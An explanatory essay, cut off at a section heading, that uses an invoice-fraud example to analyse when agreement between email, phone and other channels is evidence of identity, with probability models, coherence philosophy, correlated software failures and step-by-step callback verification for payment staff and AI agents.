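# Cross-channel consistency as a test of identity for people and AI agents

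## Channels, identity checks and the adversary

Cross-channel consistency is agreement between messages that reach someone by different routes, such as an email, a phone call and a video meeting. People often take it as a sign that a request is genuine, especially one involving money, passwords or confidential files.

A furniture maker buys steel tubing from the same supplier every month. One Tuesday, its accounts clerk receives an email in the supplier's name saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking for the outstanding €48,000 to be sent to a new account. That afternoon, a woman calls and introduces herself as the supplier's finance manager. She mentions the email and the invoice, then reads out the new account number. The clerk checks it against the email, sees that it matches, and pays.

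This clerk took more care than many. A company director in Limassol relied only on a similar email before paying, and discovered the fraud after contacting the real supplier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Limassol police investigate nearly 10000 dollar online invoice scam* (2025). But the story so far doesn't show whether the clerk's €48,000 went to the supplier or to a thief.

### The terms

The clerk is the *verifier*, meaning the person, system or AI agent that must decide whether a request is genuine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word more narrowly in its *Glossary* for digital identity, where a verifier confirms someone's identity by checking that they possess and control a password, a device or similar proof. The clerk checked no such proof, so is a verifier only in the broader sense.

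The supplier is the *principal*, the person or organization whose authority the request relies on. The finance manager acts on the principal's behalf, if she is who she says she is.

A *channel* is a route by which a message reaches the verifier. The clerk never dealt with the supplier directly, only with text in a mailbox and a voice on a phone line. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) builds a theory of computer security around this problem. There is no direct path from a person to a program, so a computer must work out from the channel who is responsible for a request. (The paper uses "principal" more broadly, for any source of requests, including channels.) In the paper's terms, a channel "speaks for" a person if a statement on that channel is reason enough to believe that the person makes the same statement. To believe that a channel speaks for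 a person, according to the paper, we must have been told so by that person or by somebody who already speaks for them. The clerk has no such assurance about the afternoon call, because only the caller's own word connects that phone line with the supplier.

An *authentication factor* is a kind of proof of identity, and NIST recognizes three kinds: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone that receives a code; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. Factors differ from channels, but people easily confuse them because they count both and feel safer with two than with one. A login page that requires a password and then a code from a device checks two factors over one channel. The clerk used two channels but checked no factors. The caller's knowledge of the invoice didn't prove identity, because anyone who had seen the invoice would have known the same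 things. Even if the clerk thought the voice sounded familiar, that wouldn't count as biometrics, because NIST reserves the term for automated recognition.

Both messages were *inbound contact*, meaning that the other party started them and therefore chose the channel. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for people who write Internet standards, uses the telephone to show why this matters. A caller can be fairly certain of having reached the right person, or at least a person at the number dialled, but the person who answers has no idea who is calling unless there is caller ID.

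A *contact on file* is a number or address that the verifier's organization recorded before the request arrived. J.P. Morgan's *JPM Call Back Guidelines* tell staff to take the number from a system of record and never from an email thread, an invoice or an attachment. Placing the call oneself is not enough if the number came from the request. Wells Fargo's *Understand business email compromise fraud* describes an employee who called to confirm a vendor's new bank details but used the number in the email, and a $620,000 payment followed.

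### Three questions in one

The clerk treated "Is this genuine?" as a single question, but it contains at least three: who is speaking, whether that person is allowed to make this request, and whether the request received is exactly the one they made.

Lampson and colleagues use *authentication* for determining who said something and *authorization* for determining who is trusted to have access. A correct answer to one question does not settle the other. Suppose the caller really did work for the supplier, but in sales, and the new account was her own. The clerk could have identified her beyond doubt, by voice, by phone number or even in person, and still sent the money to the wrong account. This is presumably why J.P. Morgan's guidelines require a conversation with the person accountable for the change, and not just any employee of the vendor.

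The question about the exact request concerns what security engineers call *data integrity*, which Rescorla and Korver describe as making sure that the data received is the data sent. In one of their examples, an attacker waits for a customer to place an online order, then changes the delivery address and leaves the rest alone. The customer is real and entitled to buy, but the goods go to the thief. In the supplier's case, the finance manager might write an honest email about a new bank, and someone who intercepts it might change the account number.

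Banks have had to deal with all three questions, because somebody must bear the loss when a bank pays on a false order. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states enact, governs wire transfers. The official comment, which the South Carolina Legislature printed alongside its own version, gives the example of a letter ordering a payment, apparently signed by a company officer. Apart from some special doctrines, the letter binds the company only if the officer both signed it and had authority to order payments. The comment also mentions a 1986 case in which a partner in a joint venture ordered a transfer from the venture's account without having authority over it. The partner was not an impostor, and the money paid a real debt.

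The comment then distinguishes three frauds. In the first, an outsider sends an order in the customer's name. In the second, the customer sends a real order, but someone changes the payee before it reaches the bank. In the third, the real order arrives intact, followed by a false amendment that names a different payee. The supplier's story, if it is a fraud, looks most like the third. The furniture maker did owe the money and the invoice was real, so only the account was new. Such a request is harder to doubt than one that is entirely invented, because nearly everything the clerk could look up would be true.

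A bank usually cannot tell who caused an electronic order to be sent, so the rules let it rely on a security procedure agreed with the customer. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*, an order that passes a commercially reasonable procedure can bind the customer "whether or not authorized". This rule decides who bears the loss without establishing that the customer sent the order. The definition in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Security procedure* covers both verifying that an order is the customer's and detecting errors in its transmission or content. Under that definition, requiring orders to come from a known email address or telephone number is not by itself a security procedure, though many offices treat it as a check.

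The matching digits mostly helped confirm the exact request, and only if the caller was honest. If someone had altered a genuine email on its way, a call from the real finance manager would have exposed the change at once. But if one stranger wrote the email and made the call, the digits would match anyway. The clerk had a fair test for alteration but treated it as a test of identity. AI agents that act on messages from people and other programs also need to distinguish these questions. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) likewise treats identity and permission as separate questions.

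### What the adversary can do

If the supplier did not send those messages, it matters what else the real sender could do. An adversary may be able to send messages that appear to come from someone else, intercept messages the verifier sends, or alter the records the verifier relies on. An adversary can have any one of these abilities without the others.

A fraudster can send messages as the supplier without access to the supplier's systems or the clerk's. For example, a fraudster can ring the clerk and make the supplier's number appear on the clerk's phone. *Scam alert fake business invoice scams*, from the Australian government's Scamwatch service, warns of this trick, called spoofing.

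In an interception, the clerk dials the supplier's true number but a fraudster answers, having persuaded the phone company to move that number to a SIM card in another phone. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* therefore lists SIM changes and number porting among the warning signs a verifier should consider before sending a login code over the telephone network.

Someone who can imitate the supplier this well cannot necessarily receive and answer messages meant for the supplier. Rescorla and Korver make the same point about computer networks, where an attacker who can forge data packets cannot necessarily receive arbitrary packets. They call an attack in which the attacker never sees the replies a *blind attack*. A machine that is not on the path between two others can put a false return address on what it sends, but the reply goes to the true owner of the address. Similarly,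 a caller can display a false phone number, but a call back to that number goes to its true owner.

Fraudsters can easily get round this by putting their own contact details in the message. Scamwatch warns that someone who replies to a false invoice email to ask about the payment details will get an answer from the scammer. The scammer doesn't need to intercept anything, because the reply goes to the address in the message. In other cases the fraudster does have access to the mailbox. Take Five's *Invoice and mandate scams*, from a British anti-fraud campaign, lists intercepting emails, gaining access to the supplier's email account and merely pretending to be the supplier as different ways of committing the same crime. A fraudster who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can send and intercept emails there, but that access doesn't let them answer the supplier's phone.

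An adversary who can alter records can defeat a verifier who does everything else properly. In the trade publication Digital Transactions, Elliott describes a bank that receives a suspicious online request for a large wire transfer and calls the customer at the preferred number in the customer's profile. That number is now the criminal's own, so the criminal answers and approves the transfer. The telephone network worked correctly, connecting the bank to the number it dialled.

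An attacker who can only send messages can sometimes get records changed. Suppose that a month before the email about the bank, the clerk had received one saying that the supplier had a new phone number, and had updated the supplier's entry. The number on file would then have been the fraudster's. NIST guards against the equivalent in logins by treating any change to a registered phone number as the binding of a new authenticator, which means the change needs the same controls as adding a new proof of identity to the account.

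The claim that an adversary "can forge every channel" tends to blur these distinctions. It may mean only that the adversary can send a convincing false message by every route, including email, text, a call in the right voice and perhaps a video meeting. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *From simple scams to sophisticated multichannel attacks* describes schemes of this sort, in which criminals combine emails and text messages with follow-up "verification" calls from spoofed numbers. An adversary who can send all of these messages may be unable to intercept a call to the supplier's office or alter the clerk's list of suppliers.

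A verifier also can't assume that the adversary is so limited. Rescorla and Korver tell designers not to assume that every attacker is off the path. In their standard model of the Internet, the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, remove and change messages, but does not control the computers at either end, where a clerk's supplier list would be kept. They consider protection extraordinarily difficult once an attacker controls one of those computers.

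### The argument from agreement

With the terms in place, the clerk's reasoning can be written out as an argument:

1. The channels agree.
2. A fraudster could not easily make them all agree.
3. So the request is genuine.

The clerk could check the first premise by comparing two strings of digits. The second premise, which is the one in dispute, is a claim about what other people are able to do, and comparing the digits can't confirm it.

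Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, defends the practice of confirming an organization's requests over a separate channel, arguing that it forces an attacker to compromise two independent channels at the same time. He thinks this is hard for two reasons. An impostor who can fake an executive's voice would have much more trouble also intercepting the executive's personal phone, and would struggle to keep up a consistent identity across media, including live video.

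These reasons concern different powers of the adversary. The difficulty of interception protects a verifier who sends something out, as the verifier does in Xavier when calling a pre-registered number, for instance. The clerk sent nothing out, so only the difficulty of imitation offered protection, and imitation took just one email and a matching phone call. Email and telephone are different technologies, but they are not necessarily independent when both messages are inbound, because one person can start both. The second premise is false for the dishonest employee in the supplier's sales department, since she can write and call as herself.

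Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, takes roughly the opposite view of the premise. In his model of fraud with AI-generated media, the adversary plans the sequence of channels: email to establish the context, a video conference to show familiar faces, then encrypted messaging to extract the payment. The adversary aims to control every route the victim could use for checking, partly through psychological pressure. A short deadline and a demand for secrecy can keep a victim from picking up another phone, even one that works. Ashraf's model is conceptual and he has yet to test its hypotheses, so it shows how the premise could fail but not how often it does. For the clerk, the value of those matching digits depends on how likely a *joint forgery* is, in which one adversary produces matching false messages in every channel the verifier consults.

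## When agreement between channels is evidence

Agreement counts in favour of a request only if it is more likely when the request is genuine than when it is fraudulent. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose every genuine supplier phones to confirm a change of bank, and one thief in twenty does the same. A confirming call then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If every thief phoned, the ratio would be 1, and the clerk at the furniture maker would learn nothing from the call, however convincing it sounded.

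The probability that a request is genuine also depends on how common fraud is. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If 1 request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the odds that a request is genuine start at 999 to 1. A confirming call with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 19,980 to 1, which leaves about 1 fraud in every 20,000 requests that pass.

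### Multiplying the channels

A verifier who wants better odds can consult more channels. Let n be the number of channels that confirm the request, not counting the one it arrived through, since every fraudulent request arrives through some channel. Let f be the chance that the adversary behind a fraudulent request places a matching false message in any given channel. Assume for now that all channels agree whenever the request is genuine.

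To combine the channels by simple multiplication, we need *conditional independence*. Two messages about the same request are obviously connected, because an honest supplier gives the same account number in both. The condition concerns what remains once we fix whether the request is genuine. Given that it is fraudulent, learning that the adversary forged the text message must not change the chance that the adversary also forged the phone call. In symbols, with E₁ and E₂ for the two confirmations and a bar for "given":

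P(E₂ | E₁, fraud) = P(E₂ | fraud)

The same must hold for genuine requests, where it does so trivially if the channels always agree.

Under this condition, the chance that all n channels agree in a fraud is fⁿ, and the likelihood ratio is 1/fⁿ. With f = 0.05 and three channels, fⁿ is 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. Out of 8 million requests, 8,000 are fraudulent, and one of those produces agreement in all three channels. The 7,992,000 genuine requests also produce agreement, so about 1 in 8 million agreeing requests is a fraud.

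A company could hardly confirm that figure from experience. If it handled 10,000 such requests a year, it would wait 800 years, on average, to see one fraud. Butler and Finelli make a similar point about software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that where failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The 8 million comes from the multiplication, so it is only as reliable as the assumption of independence behind it.

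### One adversary holding every channel

Now suppose that in a share c of frauds, a single adversary holds all the channels. In those cases they all agree. In the remaining share, 1 − c, the adversary has to forge the channels one by one and succeeds in all of them with chance fⁿ. The chance of full agreement in a fraud is therefore

c + (1 − c)fⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first doesn't change. So the total never falls below c, and the likelihood ratio never rises above 1/c, however many channels the verifier adds.

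With c = 0.3, adversaries who hold everything account for 2,400 of the 8,000 frauds, and all 2,400 pass. On average, fewer than one of the other 5,600 passes. About 1 in 3,300 agreeing requests is therefore a fraud, which is about 2,400 times the risk calculated by assuming independence.

| Confirming channels | Frauds among agreeing requests, channels independent | Frauds among agreeing requests, c = 0.3 |
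|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,983 |
| 2 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 3,312 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 3,330 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 billion | 1 in 3,331 |

Part of the difference arises because each channel is now less reliable on its own. An adversary who holds everything also holds the first channel, so a single channel carries a false confirmation in 33.5% of frauds rather than 5%. A careful company might discover this from its own records. But if it used 0.335 cubed in its estimate, it would expect 1 fraud in about 27,000 agreeing requests and still underestimate the risk eightfold, because once one channel is forged, the chance that the next is forged too rises from 33.5% to 90%.

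Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a general formula for the chance that two defences both fail. It is the product of their separate chances of failing plus their *covariance*, which measures how far they tend to fail in the same cases. For two of the channels here, the product is 0.112 and the covariance is 0.190. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some experiments with software, the covariance was much larger than the product.

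Their example is the Internet's thirteen root name servers, which computers consult when looking up addresses. If each server has a separate password that an attacker must guess, breaking into all thirteen takes thirteen times the work of breaking into one. But if they all share a defect that lets the attacker in, the extra servers add almost no work. An office can have the same weakness without anyone noticing. If email, chat and the video-meeting calendar all use one company login, a single stolen password gives access to all three, even though they look like separate channels.

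### Who bothers to try

The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. The real value of c would vary with who attempts the fraud, because c is a share of *attempted* frauds.

Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Of those, 300 come from adversaries who hold every channel and 700 from people who can do little more than send an email. The company then begins to demand three confirmations, and people learn of it. If 630 of the 700 give up, c, the share of fraudulent requests from adversaries who hold every channel, rises from 0.3 to 300 out of 370, or 0.81. The likelihood ratio of full agreement drops from 3.3 to 1.2, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

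The company is no worse off, because the same 300 frauds get through and an accepted request carries the same risk as before. But the protection now comes from would-be fraudsters staying away, and the agreement the clerk sees does very little to separate the remaining frauds from genuine requests.

It would be worse if the 700 acquired the missing abilities instead of giving up. Then c would approach 1, all 1,000 frauds would arrive with perfect agreement between channels, and an accepted request would be as likely to be fraudulent as one that nobody had checked. Littlewood and Strigini observe that attackers control the mix of attacks, and that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody closes it. So if a company now asks for three confirmations, but last year a single email was often enough, an estimate of c from last year's losses is likely to be too low.

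### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have debated the same problem with witnesses in place of channels. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) starts from the common habit of believing untrustworthy sources when their reports agree. C. I. Lewis defended this habit in a 1946 passage, quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Lewis thought that when witnesses tell the same story independently, their agreement makes it highly probable, even though each witness may be unreliable and the story may be improbable. False witnesses could tell so many different stories that two would hardly ever tell the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a large lot.

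In the supplier's case, if two unconnected liars each invented a ten-digit account number, the numbers would match about once in 10 billion times, which is the smallest f can be. But a thief who both sends the email and makes the call would give the same number each time.

Lewis set a further condition, that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour rejected this in 1985, arguing that agreement between independent witnesses could make a story credible even if none of their reports had any credibility alone. Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right on the usual definitions. The proof assumes that the reports are conditionally independent and that each one, taken alone, leaves the probability of the story unchanged, which means it has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so the combined ratio is still 1 no matter how many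 witnesses agree. Similarly, if anyone can set the sender's name on an email, and thieves use a supplier's name as readily as the supplier does, a second email with that name adds no evidence of who sent it.

Michael Huemer, who had published an argument of this kind against BonJour, later doubted both assumptions. Using different definitions of independence and of a worthless report, he showed that reports without initial credibility can together support a story. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this shows only that such cases are possible, and a critic could reply that the support doesn't follow from the new definitions. The usual definitions also fit the clerk's problem better, because they directly concern whether a thief is less likely than a supplier to produce the message.

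Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, use a detective story to show two ways that sources can fail to be independent. One source says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but that shouldn't persuade anyone if the sources had a chance to confer, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest and reported their inferences instead of what they saw.

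The second case is easy to overlook in an office. A colleague in purchasing may confirm to the clerk that the supplier has changed banks, but know this only from the same email. The colleague is honest and nobody has tampered with the conversation, but the clerk still has only one source.

Bovens and Hartmann also assume that the sources are equally reliable and only *partially reliable*, meaning that they are more likely to report something when it is true than when it is false, but can make false reports. Agreement would add no evidence if the sources were certain to tell the truth or if they answered at random. When every source makes the same claim, the model's formula for the probability of the story reduces to the independent calculation above, with f replaced by the chance that a source makes the claim if it is false divided by the chance that it does so if the claim is true.

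Under these assumptions, identical reports raise the probability of what they report. Different reports that merely fit together, such as an invoice, a rumour of a merger and a call from a lawyer, are a harder case. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) compares two sets of three reports, where each set has a 5% chance of being wholly true before any report arrives. Very reliable sources raise this to 61% for the first set and 65% for the second, but less reliable sources raise it to 17% for the first and 15% for the second. So whichever set we call more coherent, it will be less probable than the other at some level of reliability.

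The result assumes that the sources are independent and equally reliable, that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the reports say, and that any two sets can be ranked. Olsson has a separate result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. The observer is unsure whether they are reliable and revises that opinion as the reports come in. Olsson fixes the initial chance of reliability but varies the initial probability of the claim. He finds that no measure of coherence can both distinguish between such cases and always score the more probable one higher.

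Neither result shows that agreement is useless, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to get around them, such as holding more factors fixed in the comparison. But a fraud department that scored requests by how well their details fit together could not expect the score alone to track the chance of fraud, even if every source were independent.

### When the match is too good

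Extra agreement can even lower confidence, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true*. They model a police line-up in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, based on earlier experiments. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, confidence in guilt peaks below 95%, at three unanimous witnesses, and then declines as more witnesses agree.

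The decline happens because honest witnesses often fail to recognize a guilty person. A long run of unanimous identifications would be surprising even if the suspect were guilty, so bias becomes the better explanation. Gunn and colleagues find the same reasoning in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty.

They also give an example from cryptography in which confidence levels off instead of falling. A program tests whether a large number is prime by repeating a check that a non-prime number has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing. The chance that a non-prime number passes k rounds should therefore be at most 4⁻ᵏ. But if there is a chance p that a memory error has made the program accept every number, this bound becomes 4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p, which never falls below p. This is the formula for joint forgery with p in place of c. Confidence doesn't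 fall here because a real prime passes every round, just as genuine requests have so far always agreed.

Real offices are more like the line-up. A finance manager misreads a digit, quotes an old invoice or doesn't know about the new bank yet. Suppose that each channel confirms a genuine request only 90% of the time, independently of the others, while an adversary who holds every channel always makes them match. The likelihood ratio of full agreement is then

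0.9ⁿ / (c + (1 − c)fⁿ)

With f = 0.05 and c = 0.01, the ratio is 15 for one channel, 65 for two and 72 for three, then falls to 66 for four. With c = 0.3, it never exceeds 2.7, and at twelve channels it drops below 1, so perfect agreement counts against the request.

In this model, a small disagreement can be stronger evidence of identity than full agreement. If c is 0.3, the likelihood ratio is about 49 when exactly two of three channels confirm, but 2.4 when all three do. The ratio is higher with a mismatch because the mismatch rules out an adversary who controls all three channels.

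This would make a poor company rule, because the model counts a misread digit and a supplier's flat denial as the same kind of disagreement, and a thief who knew that the clerk distrusted perfect stories could easily add a harmless mistake. The effect is also small with only two or three channels. At c = 0.3, allowing for joint forgery lowers the ratio for three agreeing channels from 8,000 to 3.3, and also allowing for honest mistakes lowers it further to 2.4.

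### Programs that fail together

Channels can fail together without an adversary. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards. They have tested the assumption that safeguards fail independently more directly than anyone has for fraud. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers proposed making software reliable by having separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority answer. Some also suggested testing programs by accepting an output as correct whenever two versions agreed.

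*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities received the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 resulting programs on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference version.

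Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number would have been 127 (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). The actual number was about 100 standard deviations higher. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

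The programmers in Knight and Leveson's study had not copied from each other. The shared failures involved programmers at both universities, and about half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

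Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, they all addressed the same problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The result showed only that multiple versions might be less reliable than the multiplication predicted, not that they were useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

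Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used the same specification, models from several developers and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though the two were written in different languages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models also share errors in their answers, and that these errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

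Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times, because voting removed mistakes that only one program made. It could not remove mistakes that two members of a group shared, which correspond to c for channels.

The comparison is limited because Knight and Leveson's programmers were trying to write correct programs, while an adversary looks for whatever the safeguards have in common and deliberately exploits it. This makes independence harder to defend for channels than for programs. But a designer can also choose defences so that each is strong where the others are weak, which Littlewood and Strigini describe as a way to make joint failure rarer than independence would predict. The clerk could apply this by choosing a second channel that whoever controls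 the supplier's mailbox probably does not control, such as a call to a phone number already on file.

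## Calling back on a contact already on file

In a *callback*, the verifier ends the conversation and calls the supposed requester using contact details already on file. The clerk at the furniture maker would end the call with the finance manager, look up the supplier's number in a record older than the email, and call it. This takes a few minutes and no special equipment, but defeating it is much harder for a thief than producing an email and a phone call that match.

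### The procedure, step by step

A full callback has six steps, and what an adversary needs in order to defeat them varies from step to step.

1. End the contact. The clerk hangs up and doesn't let the caller transfer the call to a "colleague". To defeat this step, an adversary must persuade the clerk to stay on the line, or keep the line open after the clerk hangs up.
2. Find the number in a record made earlier, such as the supplier's contract or its entry in the accounts system. An adversary must have altered that record, or have got somebody in the office to alter it.
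3. Call the number. The adversary now has to intercept, which means making the supplier's calls arrive at a phone the adversary can answer.
4. State the request to the person responsible for the supplier's bank details, and ask whether they made it. If the clerk has reached the real supplier, the adversary needs an accomplice there, or an employee who will say yes without knowing. The saleswoman who wanted the money sent to her own account would succeed if the switchboard happened to put the clerk through to her.
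5. Confirm the account details. It is safer to have the supplier read out the account number than to read it to them, since a busy person may agree to digits they have hardly heard. Suppose the supplier really has changed banks, but a thief altered the account number in its email. A clerk who only asks "Have you changed banks?" will hear an honest yes and pay the thief. If the supplier reads out the number from its own records, the thief must have altered those as well.
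6. Log the result, including who called, which number they dialled, who answered and what that person said. An adversary must be able to write to the company's records, or be an employee willing to log a call that never took place. The log doesn't expose a fraud by itself, but it allows a second employee to refuse to release the payment until the entry is there.

All of this has to happen before the new details go into the payment system. In AFP (2026), the Association for Financial Professionals' yearly survey of payments fraud, a company reports that a scammer took over a vendor's mailbox, sent false invoices that went through every normal approval step, and asked for a change of bank details. Someone entered the new details before the treasury department could confirm them.

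### Why the number can't come from the request

Suppose the email about the new bank had ended with a phone number for questions. Either the supplier's finance office or a thief would answer, depending on who wrote the email, and both would confirm the change. As long as a thief would answer the phone, the call has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the clerk learns nothing from it about who wrote the email.

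Another company in the AFP report made this mistake and was lucky. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts payable team called the number in the email to confirm them. The company's system then failed to update the details correctly, so the payment went to the client's real account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire transfer, but it came back because the fraudulent account couldn't accept wires. The staff didn't speak to the real client until after the wire was returned.

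A number from an attached invoice, or from a website linked in the email, is no better. Calling back the number displayed during an incoming call reaches its true owner. But to know that the owner is the supplier, the clerk has to compare that number with the one on file, and might as well dial the number on file.

### When the verifier chooses the channel

A thief with spoofing software can make a call to the clerk appear to come from the supplier's office, but spoofing doesn't redirect the clerk's outgoing call to the thief. Voice cloning doesn't either, although it would help a thief who had already gained control of the supplier's phone.

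Confirmation by callback can have a much higher likelihood ratio than agreement among incoming messages. Suppose that of 1,000 frauds, 300 come from adversaries who can send a matching message through every incoming channel, but only 20 of those can also answer the supplier's phone. However many incoming messages agree, their ratio can't exceed 1,000/300, or about 3.3. If genuine suppliers always confirm, a confirmation by callback has a ratio of 1,000/20, or 50. Whatever the real numbers are, the callback's ratio will be higher whenever some of the people who can imitate a supplier can't answer its phone.

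The verifier can also make the choice of contact unpredictable. Suppose the supplier has five contacts on file and an adversary controls two of them. If the clerk picks one at random, the clerk has a 40% chance of reaching the adversary, who will confirm the request. The other 60% of the time, the clerk reaches an honest contact and exposes the fraud if that person denies the request.

This figure is the same whichever two contacts the adversary controls, and it doesn't depend on keeping the rule secret. If the clerk always called the first contact on the list, an adversary who found this out would need to control only that one, and the fraud would succeed every time. If the clerk calls two contacts at random, the chance that the adversary controls both is 2/5 × 1/4, or 1 in 10, so the clerk exposes 90% of such frauds. With three calls, at least one must reach an honest person.

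In a real office the clerk would catch fewer frauds, because someone in the supplier's warehouse may know nothing about bank accounts and say that the change sounds right. If honest people deny a false request only 80% of the time, one call to a random contact exposes 48% of the frauds instead of 60%. The clerk can miss fewer frauds by holding the payment and calling someone else whenever a contact says "I don't know."

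Unanswered calls are a subtler problem. Suppose each honest contact picks up half the time and the adversary always does. A clerk who calls the list in random order until somebody answers will reach an honest person only about 39% of the time. If the clerk instead sticks with the first contact chosen and waits until that person is available, the chance goes back to 60%. Waiting also delays the payment, which may be why people would rather try the next number.

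The calculation also assumes that the adversary must take over each contact separately. But anyone who can edit the supplier's entry in the accounts system can replace all five numbers at once.

### How callbacks fail

In a phone-number takeover, the phone company moves the supplier's number to the thief's SIM card, so the thief receives the clerk's call even if the clerk dials correctly. The thief also receives any login codes texted to that number. But the supplier's phone loses service, so the thief may have only a few hours before somebody notices.

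Call forwarding can be harder to spot. The supplier's phone keeps its number and can still make calls, but incoming calls go to the thief. A thief might arrange this by getting into the supplier's account with the phone company, or by persuading an employee to turn on forwarding. In either case, a clerk who suspects a problem should call a contact that doesn't depend on the same phone account.

Some fraudsters gain access to a contact's phone rather than just spoofing its number. Spoofed texts were the most common kind of mobile-phone fraud in the AFP survey, at 92%, but 36% of organizations also reported fraudulent texts from a compromised phone whose number they knew. These cases don't show that a callback would have failed, because someone who can send texts from a phone can't necessarily answer calls to it.

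A thief who plans ahead can avoid the phone network by getting the contact record changed weeks before asking for money. A request to update a phone number looks harmless, since no payment depends on it yet. To guard against this, the company can call the old number to confirm the new one. It might also refuse to use a number for callbacks until it has been on file for 30 days. By itself, this rule only delays the thief, but it gives the real supplier time to object if the company also notifies the old contact of the change.

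An adversary with none of these abilities can still talk the clerk out of calling with a plausible message. They might say that the office is moving and its phones are off, or that the supplier will stop tomorrow's delivery unless the money arrives today. So the advantage of choosing the channel disappears if the clerk is free to decide that a request doesn't need a call.

A company may not see this weakness in its own figures. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests a year to change bank details, 10 of them fraudulent, and its staff make the call 98% of the time, skipping 200 calls. If fraudsters are good at talking people out of calling, all 10 frauds could be among those 200, and the callbacks would catch none of them despite the 98% rate. It would therefore be better for the payment system to reject new details unless a call has been logged than to rely on the clerk's judgement. AFP also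 recommends setting standard turnaround times for payments and examining urgent ones closely, which would help the clerk resist a deadline.

### The modems that called back

Computer administrators in the 1980s found that even ending the contact, seemingly the easiest step, could fail. People working away from the office reached its computer through a modem, which sends data over a telephone line. Anyone who found the phone number could try to guess a password, so some organizations had the computer call its users back.

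JDEBE (1988), in *wanted*, a newsgroup post from Michigan Tech, describes a modem in use there. The user called the modem, which asked for a user name and password and then hung up. If they were valid, the modem called the phone number registered for that user and asked for both again before connecting the user to the computer. A thief with a stolen password would seem to gain nothing, because the modem would call the real user.

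Emery (1985), in *Dial Back isn't always secure*, had already explained how to defeat such systems. In many older telephone exchanges, only the caller could end a call. An attacker called the modem, entered a guessed or stolen password, and stayed on the line. The modem hung up, but the connection remained open. When the modem picked up the same line to call the real user, it dialled into the attacker's call and waited for the tone of an answering modem, which the attacker supplied. Some modems listened for a dial tone before dialling, but the attacker could play a recording of one.

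Using a second line for outgoing calls was much better, but not sufficient if that line could also receive calls. Emery described an attacker who found out its number and rang it just as the modem was about to dial. Many exchanges sent the ringing signal only every six seconds, so a call that arrived between rings could connect without the modem detecting it. Waiting a random time before calling back made this attack harder. The best arrangement was a second line that couldn't receive calls, although someone with access to the phone company's test connections might still get in. Nearly four years later, Franklin (1988), in *callbacks*, was still reminding administrators not to call back on the line the user had called in on, saying this made the callback "completely useless".

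The number on file was correct in all these attacks, and nobody had taken over the user's phone. The attacks worked because the modem treated the attacker's incoming call as its own outgoing one. A clerk can guard against the same trick by making the callback from a different phone.

### Callbacks in US payment law

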